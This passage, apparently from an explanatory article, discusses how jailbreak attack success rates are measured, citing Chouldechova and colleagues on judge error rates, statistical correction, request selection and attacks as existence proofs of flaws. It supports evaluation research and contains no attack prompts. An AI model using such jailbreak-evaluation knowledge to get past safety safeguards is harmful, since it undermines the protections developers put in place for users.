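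The choice of judge can also change which of two models from the same company appears more robust. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a language-model judge.

### Better comparisons, and attacks that need no rate

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define exactly what quantity they are measuring and choose one that would support the intended conclusion. Evaluators should also check that complying with each test request would really be harmful. They should report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack, and statistically correct the attack success rates (ASRs) if the error rates differ much. A paper that reports a best-of-many ASR for a new jailbreak should show that it beats repeating the plain request.

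Measuring the judge's errors separately for each combination of model and attack takes a lot of human labeling. A study of seven models and five attacks would need labels for 35 combinations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes reducing this work by keeping only the 41 test requests that judges handle most accurately. This raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, but it also changes what the ASR measures, because it excludes harms that are hard to judge.

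Large differences don't always need such careful correction. Suppose one system has an ASR of 90% and another 10%, with one response per request. If the judge misses at most 20% of successes and wrongly flags at most 20% of failures on each system, then by the formula the first system's true rate is at least 87.5% and the second's is at most 12.5%, apart from sampling error. The same error rates could easily reverse a difference of five points.

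Attacks can be useful even without a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks can provide an "existence proof" of a flaw and reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. A developer who receives one confirmed jailbreak can start fixing the flaw without knowing how often the attack works or how other models compare. The evaluator then doesn't need a representative list of requests or a matched number of tries, but someone still has to check that the response is harmful.
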